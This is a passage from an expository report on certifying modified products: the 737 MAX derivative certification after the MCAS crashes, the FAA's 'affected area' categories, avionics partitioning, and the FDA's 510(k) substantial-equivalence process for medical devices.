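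The team's more ambitious recommendation was to assume that a change affects the whole aircraft until the applicant shows otherwise. This would shift the risk of an overlooked connection onto the applicant, but it would also bring back some of the cost that derivative certification exists to avoid. To limit that cost, the team proposed matching the depth of each assessment to the change's effect on the aircraft as a whole. Somebody would still have to estimate that effect before knowing how thoroughly to investigate it, and the early estimate for MCAS was much too low.

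### Competing explanations

Inherited certification is one of several explanations for the crashes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gives more weight to the conduct of Boeing's managers and the FAA. It lists a lack of transparency by Boeing's management among the causes and describes what it calls a plan to downplay MCAS. According to the committee, Boeing had a commercial reason to do this. The company aimed for pilots moving from the NG to need only "Level B" training, which does not require a flight simulator, and drawing attention to a new flight-control function could have put that goal at risk.

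The Joint Authorities Technical Review says less about motives. It reports the decision to remove MCAS from the draft manual but doesn't say who made it, and Hart asks whether inadequate communication contributed to the missed hazards. Its findings are still compatible with the committee's account. An approval that depends on the applicant's description of a change is less reliable when the applicant has reason to understate the change.

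Secrecy is only part of the explanation. The angle-of-attack sensors were not secret, and Boeing based an important assumption about pilots on guidance the FAA had published. According to the guidance, a pilot who feels heavy forces on the controls will act immediately to relieve them, for example by adjusting the stabilizer. Boeing used this assumption in its hazard assessment for the MAX and for other models, but the crews of the two aircraft that crashed did not respond that way.

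If engineers wrongly assume that pilots will correct a failure promptly, they will grade the failure as less serious than it is, which justifies less protection in the design. Hart's letter argues that designers should instead remove or reduce hazards and depend as little as possible on the pilot. The assumption was also less safe in practice than it looked in isolation, because a crew that relieves a control force quickly in a test may respond more slowly when the same faulty sensor is also setting off other warnings.

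Delegation helps explain why nobody outside the project corrected these errors. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to make certification findings on the agency's behalf, and the FAA office overseeing Boeing delegated a high percentage of the findings for the MAX. The international team found that too few FAA specialists may have been involved and that some had limited knowledge of important technical aspects. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed work on it was adequate. The team also heard reports of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the agency.

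The two investigations disagree about how much this discredits the system. The House committee called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and attributed it to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The international team held that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator is sufficiently involved. The team's own findings give limited reassurance about that condition, because an agency with too few experts may not know which decisions it should have kept for itself.

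Together, these explanations account for different parts of what happened. Wrong assumptions about pilots made an MCAS failure appear manageable. Boeing then changed the software without consistently revising the analyses, and the FAA was poorly placed to notice. The derivative process also contributed, because it directed attention to individual changes and away from the old sensors and alerting arrangement.

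Certifying the MAX as a new type would have changed some of this. Boeing would have had to meet the current alerting rule and have the angle-of-attack system examined as part of a new aircraft. But Boeing could still have relied on the FAA's guidance about pilots, and its employees could still have made many of the findings. A new certificate would not by itself have corrected the failure to update the hazard assessments. The international team linked that failure to the general certification process, which it said might need more "feedback paths" for design changes during a multi-year project. On this evidence, a new type certificate would probably have made the crashes less likely but would not have ruled them out.

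### The 2020 act and the last two MAX models

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which added requirements for safety assessments and for evaluating how crews interact with aircraft. Two MAX models, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10, had not yet been approved.

A law that Congress amended in 2022 also bars the FAA from approving an airliner design without a crew alerting system that has certain functions, if the manufacturer applied for approval on or after 27 December 2020. According to Air Data News' *FAA to review Boeing 737 MAX 10 crew alerting system*, the amendment exempted the MAX 10 from the updated standard. Boeing had first kept the old alerting arrangement through an FAA exception, and the amendment allowed it to do so again.

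In return, Congress required two improvements across the MAX family. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) describes them as a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" and a means for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. The first calculates the angle of attack from other measurements, which provides a check on the physical sensors. The second lets the crew silence alarms that a faulty reading may have set off. These improvements address the dependence on a sensor and the confusion in the cockpit, but they leave the older alerting arrangement in place.

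The FAA (2026) approved the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after what it called almost a decade of review. It required changes to the flight-control software and the alerting system, and required a redesigned engine anti-ice system to prevent overheating that could weaken the surrounding structure. The agency said it had carried out or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerting. These are largely the areas in which the international team had found the FAA's earlier involvement inadequate.

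The FAA approved the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, calls it the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 act. In the agency's announcement, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said the decision followed "a thorough review of the aircraft's design and safety requirements". Boeing reported nearly 1,000 test flights and more than 2,000 flight hours. The company expects the first deliveries in 2027, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. aviation regulator approves long-delayed 737 Max 10 for service* (2026).

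Despite the longer review, the MAX 10 is still a derivative, which the FAA approved, like the MAX 7, by amending an existing type certificate. The FAA has also continued to delegate work to Boeing. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) allowed Boeing to resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, after eight months of data on production quality. These certificates cover individual aircraft as they leave the factory, so the decision did not let Boeing approve new designs.

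The MAX 10's approval triggered two deadlines for the rest of the family. From 20 October 2027, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate for any 737 MAX unless its approved design includes the two improvements. From 20 October 2029, nobody may operate a MAX without them, so airlines must modify the aircraft they already have. The restrictions cover US-registered aircraft of all five models listed in the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, including the MAX 8, the model involved in both crashes.

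The older derivatives therefore also need the improvements made for the newest one, the MAX 10. The FAA plans to evaluate the design changes for those models rather than rely on its approval for the MAX 10, and then to monitor whether Boeing gives airlines the instructions in time.

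## The assumption that a change stays local

Boeing did not change the 737's angle-of-attack sensors for the MAX, but a false reading could do much more harm once MCAS relied on them. Safety evidence about a part covers it only under certain conditions, such as the loads it carries, the data it receives, the equipment that relies on it and the way people use it. After a change elsewhere in the product, the old evidence for an unchanged part still holds only if it covers the part's new conditions.

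Evidence about a part still applies after a change if it covers the full range of conditions that the part will then meet. Suppose engineers have tested a bracket to 1,000 newtons, and it carried at most 600 newtons in the original aircraft. If a new engine raises the load to 800 newtons, the test still shows that the bracket is strong enough. If the load rises to 1,100 newtons, the test no longer shows this, even though the bracket itself has not changed.

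The assumption that a change stays local holds if engineers can draw a boundary around the change such that all the old evidence about everything outside it still applies to the modified product. It can fail because the change affects the whole product, or because its effects are limited but the engineers have drawn the boundary in the wrong place.

### Small changes and unaltered parts

The size of a change is a poor guide to how far its effects reach. If a manufacturer replaces a single cockpit display, a fault in the new one could mislead the crew about other systems. But the FAA committee's July 2026 addendum would not require a manufacturer upgrading the whole flight deck to reassess the system that moves the landing gear, because that system plays no part in how the instruments work or fail.

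A change can also affect parts that the manufacturer didn't alter. In one example from the FAA's 2016 guidance, a manufacturer adds winglets, which increase the bending force where the wing meets the body. The wing box, the main load-bearing structure inside the wing, has enough spare strength, so the manufacturer doesn't change it. The FAA still counts it as affected because it now carries greater loads.

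Conversely, changing a part can leave some of its properties unaffected. If a manufacturer changes the fitting that holds a passenger seat, the seat's structure needs new evidence of strength, but its fabric burns as it did before, so the old fire test still applies. Engineers therefore have to assess each finding about a part separately, because a change may invalidate only some of them.

The FAA's guidance lists six questions to help engineers decide which areas a change affects. An engineer can look up the answers to several of them, such as whether an area differs from the baseline or belongs to a system that now works differently. The last is whether the area's existing compliance has become invalid, which is what the engineer is using the list to find out. The list is useful, but two competent engineers could use it and draw different boundaries around the affected area.

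### The four categories

The FAA committee says the boundary of the affected area has historically been one of the most contentious parts of the process. Its first proposal let manufacturers raise cost and proportionality while they were still drawing that boundary. After the international authorities rejected this in August 2025, the committee agreed to a new proposal. A manufacturer would first establish where conditions have changed, and only after that ask for exceptions where the newer rules would be impractical. Of the 22 members who voted on the addendum, none opposed it and six attached comments or exceptions.

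The applicant divides the aircraft into components, functions and characteristics, and puts each into one of four categories. The committee works through the example of an invented helicopter whose maker replaces the three-bladed main rotor with a four-bladed one on a longer mast and raises the maximum weight.

| Category | What belongs in it | Helicopter example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
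| 1. Directly affected | Whatever the maker deliberately changes | New blades, hub and mast | New demonstration of compliance |
| 2. Indirectly affected | Items the maker did not set out to change, but whose conditions have clearly changed | Strength of the existing gearbox under the new rotor's loads | New demonstration of compliance |
| 3. Undetermined | Items whose conditions may have changed | Margin against ground resonance, a destructive vibration that can build up on the ground | Investigation, leading to category 2 or 4 |
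| 4. Unaffected | Items whose conditions have not changed | Materials and part design of the airframe | Original demonstration still valid |

No item may stay undetermined in the final certification plan. The applicant must investigate each one by analysis or testing, and an item counts as affected if the applicant does not investigate it or the results are inconclusive. If unexamined items counted as unaffected, a manufacturer could reduce its workload by not investigating them. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to investigate early, because an indirect effect discovered late in a project extends the work and delays approval.

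The default helps only with items that someone has already doubted. An engineer who sees no connection between a change and a distant component will classify the component as "unaffected", and the framework requires no further investigation of components in that category. The FAA can disagree with the classification, but its staff would have to notice a connection that the manufacturer's engineers had missed.

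### Finding the edge of a new wing

The committee's clearest example of an investigation concerns an airliner that receives a wing with a new aerodynamic shape. The wing is directly affected. The part of the fuselage that holds the wing is indirectly affected, because the forces at the attachment points will differ. The fuselage further forward and aft is classed as undetermined at first.

To find out how far a change affects the fuselage, the manufacturer can build a computer model of the structure or fit strain gauges, which measure how much a material stretches, along the fuselage. Pilots then fly a set of manoeuvres, and engineers compare the readings with those from the original aircraft. Where the readings differ, the structure is affected, and the engineers must check further along until the readings are identical. The original evidence still applies to the fuselage beyond that point.

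This works unusually well because a fuselage is a continuous structure and engineers understand how force passes along it. If the loads stop differing at one point, engineers have good physical reason to expect no difference beyond it. They can also compare the new readings with readings from the old aircraft. But "identical" means only identical within the gauges' precision and during the manoeuvres flown. The gauges also measure only strain, so they would not show that the new wing had changed a cable's routing or the aircraft's handling.

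### Why old data do not shrink the affected area

The bracket that now carries 800 newtons meets the criterion set out above, because its old evidence covers loads up to 1,000 newtons. Under the committee's proposal it is still affected, because its conditions have changed. The manufacturer must show compliance again, but it can cite the old test to do so. The FAA had already said that extrapolating from existing data does not make an area unaffected.

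After a significant change, an unaffected bracket still has to meet only the original rule, but an affected one may have to meet a stricter rule, and passing the old test may not be enough to show that it does.

The committee does not consistently apply its rule on reusing data, under which changed conditions make an area affected however large the old margin was. In the worked example, the helicopter's gearbox once passed a test of how long it could run after losing its oil, and the higher maximum weight may mean that test is no longer representative. Yet the example treats the gearbox's performance as unaffected if the new conditions fall within the earlier test's conservative ones. An official could therefore hold the gearbox to the rules in force in January 2026 or to the older ones, depending on which passage they followed. The stricter reading fits better with the guidance on the wing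 box, which the FAA counts as affected despite its spare strength.

### Requirements that widen the boundary

Some safety requirements apply to the whole aircraft, so an engineer who looks only at physical connections will define the affected area too narrowly. Suppose a manufacturer replaces a single cockpit display. The display connects to its mounting bracket and the nearby wiring, but section 25.1309, the general systems rule, also requires the manufacturer to consider what happens when the display fails. A wrong reading might combine with a fault elsewhere, or mislead the crew about an emergency. The affected area must therefore include every system that contributes to such a failure, along with older equipment in the same compartment that the new display might heat or shake.

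How far to widen the area depends on the hazard, so the same component can have a different boundary for each one. For metal fatigue, the committee would have engineers follow the load through the structure. For lightning, they would follow the electrical path through the aircraft, and for a wireless access point, the network an intruder could move through. For a new cockpit alert, they would consider how the crew would cope with it alongside the existing alerts during an emergency.

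### When checking costs as much as testing

Investigating whether a change affects an area is worthwhile only if it takes less work than it might save. The committee concedes that in many complex systems a manufacturer cannot practically prove that conditions are unchanged without "essentially repeating the full demonstration of compliance itself". In such cases the area counts as affected.

The helicopter's new rotor, for example, changes how the aircraft handles, which might increase the minimum crew's workload. To find out, the maker would have pilots fly it in normal and degraded conditions and assess the workload. The committee expects this evaluation to be much the same as the one needed to show compliance, so it moves crew workload into the affected category.

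Suppose that treating an area as affected costs *D*, including any redesign that the newer rules would require, that investigating costs *I*, and that the investigation has probability *p* of showing the area to be unaffected. A manufacturer that investigates can expect to spend *I* + (1 − *p*)*D* instead of *D*, so investigating saves money only when *I* is less than *pD*. For the rear of a fuselage, *I* may be small and *p* high. For crew workload, *I* is close to the cost of the demonstration, so investigating cannot save money unless the newer rules would also force an expensive redesign.

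Derivative approval therefore makes economic sense only if the change stays local and checking the conditions a part operates under costs less than checking again that the part is safe.

### How effects spread

A change can physically affect a part even when no drawing shows a connection between them. In another example from the FAA's guidance, a manufacturer lengthens an airliner's fuselage by 20 feet and replaces its two-wheel landing gear with four-wheel gear to carry the extra weight. The access covers on the wing's fuel tanks are unchanged, but the new wheels throw debris at the wing in a different pattern. The manufacturer wants to keep the old covers, arguing that redesigning them would be impractical. The FAA refuses, partly because debris broke such a cover in an earlier accident and started a fatal fire.

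Rushby (2001) discusses a similar case, Concorde's tyres, in *Modular Certification*, a report for NASA. Concorde's designers could list the ways the tyres interacted with the rest of the aircraft in normal operation. The tyres bore its weight on the runway and passed on heat after the wheels retracted. But a disintegrating tyre could also pierce a fuel tank in the wing. Rushby argues more generally that engineers define the interfaces between components for normal operation, whereas certification is largely about abnormal operation, when a hazard may spread from one component to another outside those interfaces.

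Programs can interfere with each other through shared data. One may send another a wrong value or overwrite memory that the other is using. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) gives the example of the Phobos 1 spacecraft and attributes its loss to keyboard input that overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function. The program that causes such damage may keep working normally, so testing it alone could miss the problem.

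One program can affect another through timing, even when all the data are correct. If one program occupies a shared processor for too long, another may respond too late to be safe. Attempts to make communication more reliable can worsen these delays. For example, a program that waits for an acknowledgement before continuing will wait indefinitely if the program that should send it has failed.

A change to one system can affect another that has no direct link to it, through the people who use both. A pilot who must respond to a new alert has less attention for the existing ones, so a change to one display can affect how safely the crew uses another. A change can also affect distant parts by altering how the aircraft is used. The committee treats the helicopter's pattern of flying as unaffected by the new rotor, unless its mission changes. If operators used the higher weight limit to do different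 work, parts far from the rotor could experience loads that no earlier test had covered. Similarly, the first Ariane 5 reused software from Ariane 4 but flew a different path from the one the software was designed for.

### Building boundaries into the design

Engineers can design a product from the start so that the effects of later changes have few ways to spread. In the federated architecture of the 737 MAX, for example, a fault in one function's computer is unlikely to disable another's.

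Separate computers are expensive, heavy and hard to coordinate, and by 1999 a large modern airliner could have as many as 50 processors among its major functions. Manufacturers therefore began moving to *integrated modular avionics*, in which several functions share a computer. *Partitioning* uses hardware and software to restore the separation that sharing removes. Rushby proposes a demanding standard, under which partitioning should contain faults as effectively as giving each function its own processor and dedicated communication lines.

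Meeting this standard takes two kinds of protection. Spatial partitioning stops one program from altering another's code or private data, or from commanding its devices. Hardware called a memory management unit usually enforces this by checking or translating each memory address a program tries to use. Temporal partitioning stops one program from affecting the service another receives from a shared resource, including how quickly and regularly it gets access. With both protections, a program that performs an isolated function behaves the same way whether the other partitions are full or empty. Engineers can then test it alone and keep the results when a program in another partition changes.

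Partitioning can save a lot of work because regulators demand more evidence for software whose failure would be more serious. Under DO-178B, the predecessor to today's aviation software guidance, DO-178C, Level A covered software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure. Without partitioning, a minor program that shares a computer with Level A software must also meet Level A, because a fault in it could damage the critical software.

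The partitioning mechanism then becomes one of the most critical parts of the system, because evidence about every partition depends on evidence about the mechanism. Memory management units are often more complicated than partitioning requires, which makes them harder to verify. Radiation can also flip a single bit inside one, which could systematically send a program's memory references into another program's space.

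### Fixed interfaces and recorded changes

Partitions still have to exchange information. A thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow an aircraft after landing, may use data from the engine's controller. To examine the two programs separately, Rushby adapts *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Engineers write down what each program assumes about the other and what it guarantees. They then show that each program keeps its guarantees, assuming the other keeps its own. This reasoning is circular, so it can be unsound unless engineers set it up carefully.

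Certification also needs guarantees about what happens after a fault. The engine controller might normally guarantee accurate data, but after a software failure guarantee only that the engine will stay under control or shut down. Each guarantee has a level, with 0 for normal operation and higher numbers for worse states. If a component has internal faults of severity *i*, and all its neighbours deliver guarantees at level *i* or better, the component must also deliver a guarantee at level *i* or better. This prevents a fault in one component from causing a worse one in the next.

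Rushby developed the method so that manufacturers could certify components separately, but it can also be used to judge a modified component. If a new version of the engine controller keeps every guarantee and needs no new assumptions, the evidence about the thrust reverser's software still holds. The written assumptions set the range of conditions *E* in advance, and partitioning prevents a change from adding to *N* by a route the interface does not describe.

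Regulators have partly adopted this approach. The industry document DO-297 sets out how to develop and approve integrated modular avionics, and the FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013) accepts it as one way to show compliance. EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* builds on the same document and introduces incremental certification, which lets applicants obtain credit for parts of a system before completing the whole. The EASA guidance applies to platforms with applications that different teams design, verify and integrate independently. It also applies once a manufacturer adds a second, independently developed application to a platform that started with one.

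New hardware can weaken the partitioning that keeps programs from affecting each other. DO-297 dates from 2005, before aircraft makers adopted multicore processors, which run several programs at once. Programs on different cores can slow each other down by competing for the same memory. *Incremental Assurance of Multicore Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* proposes verifying the platform and each application independently, but only if engineers have checked the partitioning for this kind of interference.

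In functional safety, engineers also rely on *impact analysis*, a documented study of what a proposed change could affect. For software, they typically start from the altered code and trace which other code calls it, which data it shares, which safety requirements it supports and which tests cover it. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, gives guidance on assessing software against IEC 61508-3, the software part of the IEC 61508 standard. It expects developers to justify every modification by reference to impact analysis records, approve it and trace it to a change request. Developers must also keep master copies of the software for as long as it is in use. An assessor can then see what the engineers considered and exactly which version they examined. The records won't show a dependency that nobody traced, so an impact analysis is most reliable when partitions and interfaces already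 limit the number of possible dependencies.

Partitioning computers also does not prevent effects that pass through the aircraft itself. On many aircraft, one computer sets the engines' thrust and another sets the angle of the nose, but both affect the aircraft's speed and flight path. Rushby quotes an engineer who described the two systems as constantly upsetting each other, so much that turbulence could make the ride unacceptable. Manufacturers added more modes to manage the problem, and the growing number of modes confused pilots. Separating the computers had contained computer faults but led to poor coordination between functions that affect each other in flight.

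### Products without such boundaries

Because of these limits, Rushby concludes that certifying parts of an aircraft separately is not feasible in general. For software, it becomes feasible only with partitioning, stated assumptions and an account of how each component fails. These conditions may be getting harder to meet, because the chairs of the FAA's committee wrote in their 2024 report that manufacturers now extensively integrate systems that were traditionally independent.

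If a product has no reliable internal boundaries, most of its unaltered parts are initially undetermined. Engineers cannot use the design to show that the change leaves these parts unaffected, and showing that a program has no unintended effects is generally much harder than showing that it does its job. Under the committee's default, undetermined parts count as affected, so the manufacturer has to examine nearly the whole product again. The old evidence still helps engineers choose tests and recognise unexpected results, but it no longer justifies leaving a test out.

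A manufacturer could instead look for the boundary by experiment, as with the strain gauges, measuring the old and new versions to see where the differences stop. That method depends on knowing which direction to look and having reason to think that effects fade with distance. Engineers cannot assume either in software without partitions, or in a neural network, where training can adjust all the weights at once. Matching results on a hundred tests would not by themselves show that the two versions will agree on the next one.

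## How a medical device is cleared by comparison with an earlier one

Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, which starts from its own earlier design and works out how much of it a change affects, a medical device company can compare its new device with a competitor's product, called the predicate. If the FDA finds the two substantially equivalent, the company can sell the new device, and other companies can then cite it as a predicate. The procedure is called 510(k) after the section of the US law on food, drugs and devices that requires companies to notify the FDA at least 90 days before marketing such a device.

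### Three routes to the US market

Since 1976, US law has divided medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices also need special controls, which may include performance standards or monitoring after sale. Class III is mainly for devices that sustain life or could cause serious harm, when the FDA knows too little to rely on general and special controls. These devices typically need premarket approval, a stricter route that does not rely on comparison with an earlier device, called a predicate.

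A new device automatically falls into Class III, however simple it is, unless the FDA finds it substantially equivalent to a suitable device already on the market, called its predicate. A 510(k) clearance therefore permits the sale and also puts the new device in the same class as its predicate, under the same requirements.

This would leave a harmless but novel device in Class III because it has no predicate. Its maker can instead request *De Novo* classification, in which the FDA decides whether general and special controls are enough to make the device reasonably safe and effective. Once the FDA has classified a device this way, later devices can use it as their predicate.

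Companies use the 510(k) far more than the other two routes. In the year ending in September 2025, the FDA received 4,151 510(k)s and 69 De Novo requests, according to its *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. It also received 90 submissions in the category made up mostly of new premarket approval applications and major changes to approved devices. The 510(k) is also quicker than premarket approval. For submissions from fiscal year 2023, the average time to a decision was 127 days for a 510(k) and 302 for premarket approval.

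Companies also often modify devices approved under the stricter route, premarket approval. *US FDA issues 2025 annual report medical device regulatory activities*, by the consultancy Emergo by UL, gives a rough count of 3,238 510(k)s, 27 De Novo requests and 41 premarket approvals authorised in 2025. The count also includes 2,210 supplements to existing premarket approvals, which companies file to change devices the FDA has already approved.

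### The FDA's flowchart

FDA reviewers follow a chart with up to six decisions:

| Step | Decision | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the predicate legally marketed? | Go to step 2 | Not equivalent |
| 2 | Do the devices have the same intended use? | Go to step 3 | Not equivalent |
| 3 | Do they have the same technological characteristics? | Equivalent | Go to step 4 |
| 4 | Do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? | Not equivalent | Go to step 5a |
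| 5a | Are the proposed test methods acceptable? | Go to step 5b | Not equivalent |
| 5b | Do the data show equivalence? | Equivalent | Not equivalent |

If the FDA refuses clearance because the device has no valid predicate, has a new intended use or raises a different kind of safety question, the device stays in Class III, and the company must seek premarket approval or, if the device is eligible, De Novo classification. If the only problem is inadequate performance data, the company can submit a new 510(k) with better data.

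The predicate, the earlier device used for comparison, can be a device that was on sale before 28 May 1976 and does not need premarket approval, a device that the FDA has placed in Class I or II, or a device that it has cleared through an earlier 510(k). A device cannot be a predicate if the FDA has taken it off the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded. In its draft guidance *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*, the FDA also favours predicates with no design-related recall, but following such guidance is voluntary.

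A device's intended use is its general purpose, while its *indications for use* are the conditions and patients it is meant for. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014), a lawyer's defence of the 510(k), cites the example of a Biomet knee system. Its intended use is to replace the knee joint, and its indications include painful arthritis and the failure of an earlier joint replacement.

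Two devices can have different indications and still share an intended use, as long as comparing them remains informative. In one FDA example, a company has a surgical device cleared for destroying heart tissue and now wants to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The technology is similar, but for this treatment the surgeon must create long lines of scar tissue in a maze-like pattern. This raises the risk of blocking the heart's own signals or damaging nearby tissue, and only a study of patients' outcomes can show whether the treatment works. The FDA therefore considers treating atrial fibrillation a new intended use and requires premarket approval.

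The FDA has some freedom in how narrowly it defines a device's intended use. Cytori Therapeutics argued that its devices for extracting stem cells from fat had the same intended use as devices that collect cells from blood and bone marrow. The FDA defined the use by the type of tissue and refused clearance. Shapiro recounts that a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2013, deferring to the agency's scientific judgement.

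Reviewers normally take the intended use from the company's proposed labelling, so the company has considerable control over the answer at this step. If the FDA thinks people are reasonably likely to use the device for another purpose and that this could cause harm, it can attach limitations to the clearance.

**Steps 3 and 4.** Technological characteristics include materials, design, energy source and software. Two devices rarely match in all of these, so most reviews continue to step 4, where the FDA looks for safety questions that did not apply to the predicate. For example, a company might replace a mechanical tool for dissecting embryos with a laser that does the same job. The FDA would find the laser not equivalent because it produces heat, and reviewers of the mechanical tool did not have to consider how heat affects an embryo.

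At step 4, the FDA considers what kind of question the new device raises, and at step 5 it considers the answer. For example, an implant material that wears out faster than the old one raises a familiar question about wear, so the device would pass step 4 but might fail step 5 on the data. In practice, the FDA rarely refuses a device at step 4.

**Step 5.** The agency looks for the least burdensome evidence needed for a decision. It considers first a description of the device, then laboratory tests, then animal studies or tests of how the material affects living tissue. It asks for data from patients when these are not enough, as it did in 2014 for fewer than 10 per cent of the 510(k)s reviewed by its main device office.

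A new device need not match its predicate on every measure of risk. According to the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018), reviewers can weigh an increase in risk against a change in benefit when deciding whether the new device is "as safe and effective" as the predicate.

The FDA rarely refuses a submission outright, but it often asks for more evidence. By the end of September 2025, it had completed 2,989 initial reviews of submissions from fiscal year 2025, and 1,976 of them led to a request for additional information. It had decided 1,914 submissions, of which it found 45, or about 2 per cent, not equivalent, and another 1,550 were still pending. The 2 per cent figure understates how often companies fail, because it leaves out submissions that closed without a decision, including those that companies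 withdrew.

### A knee implant with a new coating

A worked example in the FDA's 2014 guidance follows a hypothetical knee implant through most of the chart. A company wants to sell a total knee implant with a coating, X, that no knee implant on the market has. Its predicate is a legally marketed knee implant with a different coating, A, so the device passes step 1.

Both devices replace the knee joint, so they have the same intended use. If the company had chosen an uncoated implant as the predicate, and no coated implant had ever been used in the knee, the FDA would probably have found a new intended use, because coated and uncoated implants attach to the body in different ways.

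At step 3, the answer is no, because the two coatings have different chemical profiles. The reviewers then ask whether coating X could harm the surrounding tissue or affect how firmly the implant stays in place. Both questions also applied to coating A, so the new coating raises no different questions and the review moves on to the evidence.

A hip implant with coating X is already on the market. It cannot be the predicate because it has a different intended use, but the company can cite it as a *reference device* to justify its test methods. The company argues that the methods used to measure the coating's strength, abrasion resistance and tissue compatibility on the hip implant also suit the knee implant. The FDA accepts this because the length of contact with the body and the mechanical tests are directly relevant to both joints. It might not have accepted methods developed for the same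 coating on a heart implant.

The reference device supports only the methods, so the company still has to show at step 5b that the coated knee performs as well as its predicate. The FDA illustrates this comparison with a blood glucose meter. The meter's manufacturer checks its readings against those of an accurate laboratory instrument, and the FDA compares the new meter's errors with the predicate's errors, measured in the same way. Home glucose meters have a fairly high total error because of the limits of their technology, so the new meter can have a similarly high error and still be equivalent.

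### Why a company may not split its predicate

Suppose the company with the laser for dissecting embryos cites two predicates, the mechanical tool for its intended use and a surgical laser for its technology. Neither predicate provides evidence about what a laser does to an embryo, which is the main safety question about the new device, even though each comparison looks sound on its own.

The FDA calls this a *split predicate* and does not allow it. A company must be able to complete steps 1 to 4 with a single predicate, so at least one earlier device must combine the same purpose with technology similar enough to raise the same questions. The legal standard concerns safety in use, and reviewing the purpose and the technology in two separate devices can miss a hazard that arises only when they are combined.

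Companies can still cite several predicates that share an intended use. For example, a new dialysis catheter might have an external section like one predicate's and a tip like another's. A company can also combine several measuring devices into a single patient monitor if each has a predicate. The FDA accepts this because it assumes that measuring one vital sign does not interfere with measuring the others.

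That is the assumption of locality again. Engineers can test it more easily in a patient monitor than in an airliner, because they can run the measurements separately and together and compare the readings. But a list of predicates cannot show that it holds, because none of the earlier devices contained the whole combination.

### When a company changes its own device

A company that modifies a device it already sells must first decide whether the change requires a new submission to the FDA. Section 807.81 of Title 21 requires a new 510(k) for a major change in intended use, or for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", such as a significant change in design, material, energy source or manufacturing process. Because the test is what a change *could* do, a company cannot avoid a submission merely by showing that the modified device turned out to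 be safe.

The company applies this test itself. If it concludes that it needs no new clearance, it documents its reasons and sells the modified device. In aviation, the FAA makes the final decision on how to classify a major change.

The FDA published two guidance documents in 2017 on when a modified device needs a new 510(k), one for changes in general and one for software. It advises companies to start with a risk assessment and then test the modified device. An unexpected test result can mean that they need a new 510(k) after all. A software update generally doesn't need one if it only strengthens cybersecurity or restores the device to its cleared specification. It generally does if it creates a new risk of significant harm or could significantly affect how well the device performs its clinical function.

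The cybersecurity exemption applies only if the update has no other effect on the device. To use the exemption, a company needs an impact analysis like those in functional safety. If the analysis misses a dependency, the company may wrongly conclude that it has nothing to submit, and the update would then reach patients without FDA review.

When a change needs clearance, the company can often submit a *Special 510(k)*, a procedure for changes to its own device that it can evaluate with well-established methods. The FDA aims to review these submissions in 30 days instead of 90. Whichever type of 510(k) the company uses, the earlier version can serve as the predicate, and the FDA focuses on how the changes affect safety and effectiveness. For some AI-enabled devices, the FDA can also authorise a plan for future changes.

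Under the FDA's draft *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification [510(k)] Submissions* (2023), a company that wants to reuse patient data from an earlier version of a device should justify why those data would be representative of the new one. It may also need laboratory tests to show that the two versions are comparable. Clearance of the earlier version therefore does not by itself make its clinical results applicable to the new one.

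### Does equivalence show that a device is safe?

The central criticism of the 510(k) is that a device that matches an unsafe predicate may also be unsafe. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this criticism in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). The case concerned a pacemaker lead, the wire that carries signals to the heart, which the FDA had cleared in 1982. After the lead failed, the patient, Lora Lohr, sued Medtronic under state law, and the company argued that federal regulation of the device barred the claims. The Court disagreed, partly because the 510(k) review had established that the lead was equivalent to an earlier device, not that it was safe. The Court cited testimony that the average review took only 20 hours.

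In 2011 the FDA received advice on how to improve the 510(k) from the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the US government on health. The institute recommended replacing the procedure altogether. Its committee concluded that clearance could not become an evaluation of safety and effectiveness as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device. It also found that nobody had systematically reviewed the individual Class II devices already on sale in 1976, to which later devices could claim equivalence. The committee did not say that devices on the market were unsafe, and it saw no public health crisis.

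Shapiro replies that both the Court and the committee described an obsolete procedure. Congress enacted the current definition of substantial equivalence in 1990, eight years after the clearance in *Lohr*. Under that definition, a company whose device differs technologically from one legally on the market must show that the new device is as safe and effective, and the FDA can demand clinical data. Early submissions could be short narratives, but some now run to thousands of pages. Shapiro calls the 20-hour figure "mythical".

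This is a good answer to the claim that the FDA does not examine safety, but not to the logical objection. If the FDA was wrong about the predicate, accurate data showing that the new device performs just as well will lead the FDA to repeat its mistake.

Shapiro also argues that comparison draws on experience with similar devices. Doctors have used many types of device for decades, and FDA reviewers often ask companies to address problems found in similar products. But in a premarket approval, the FDA generally cannot rely on another company's data without that company's permission. Without a comparator, the agency and the applicant may also spend much of the review negotiating how good the results have to be.

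The law does not require a predicate to have any particular record of use, although experience with that type of device is useful evidence. Shapiro examined 200 clearances from 2013 and 2014, which cited 393 predicates. The median predicate was 53 months old, long enough for some problems to appear, but the youngest was one month old. A company comparing its device with that one could draw on test results and experience with older products, but would have almost no evidence of how the predicate itself performed in patients.

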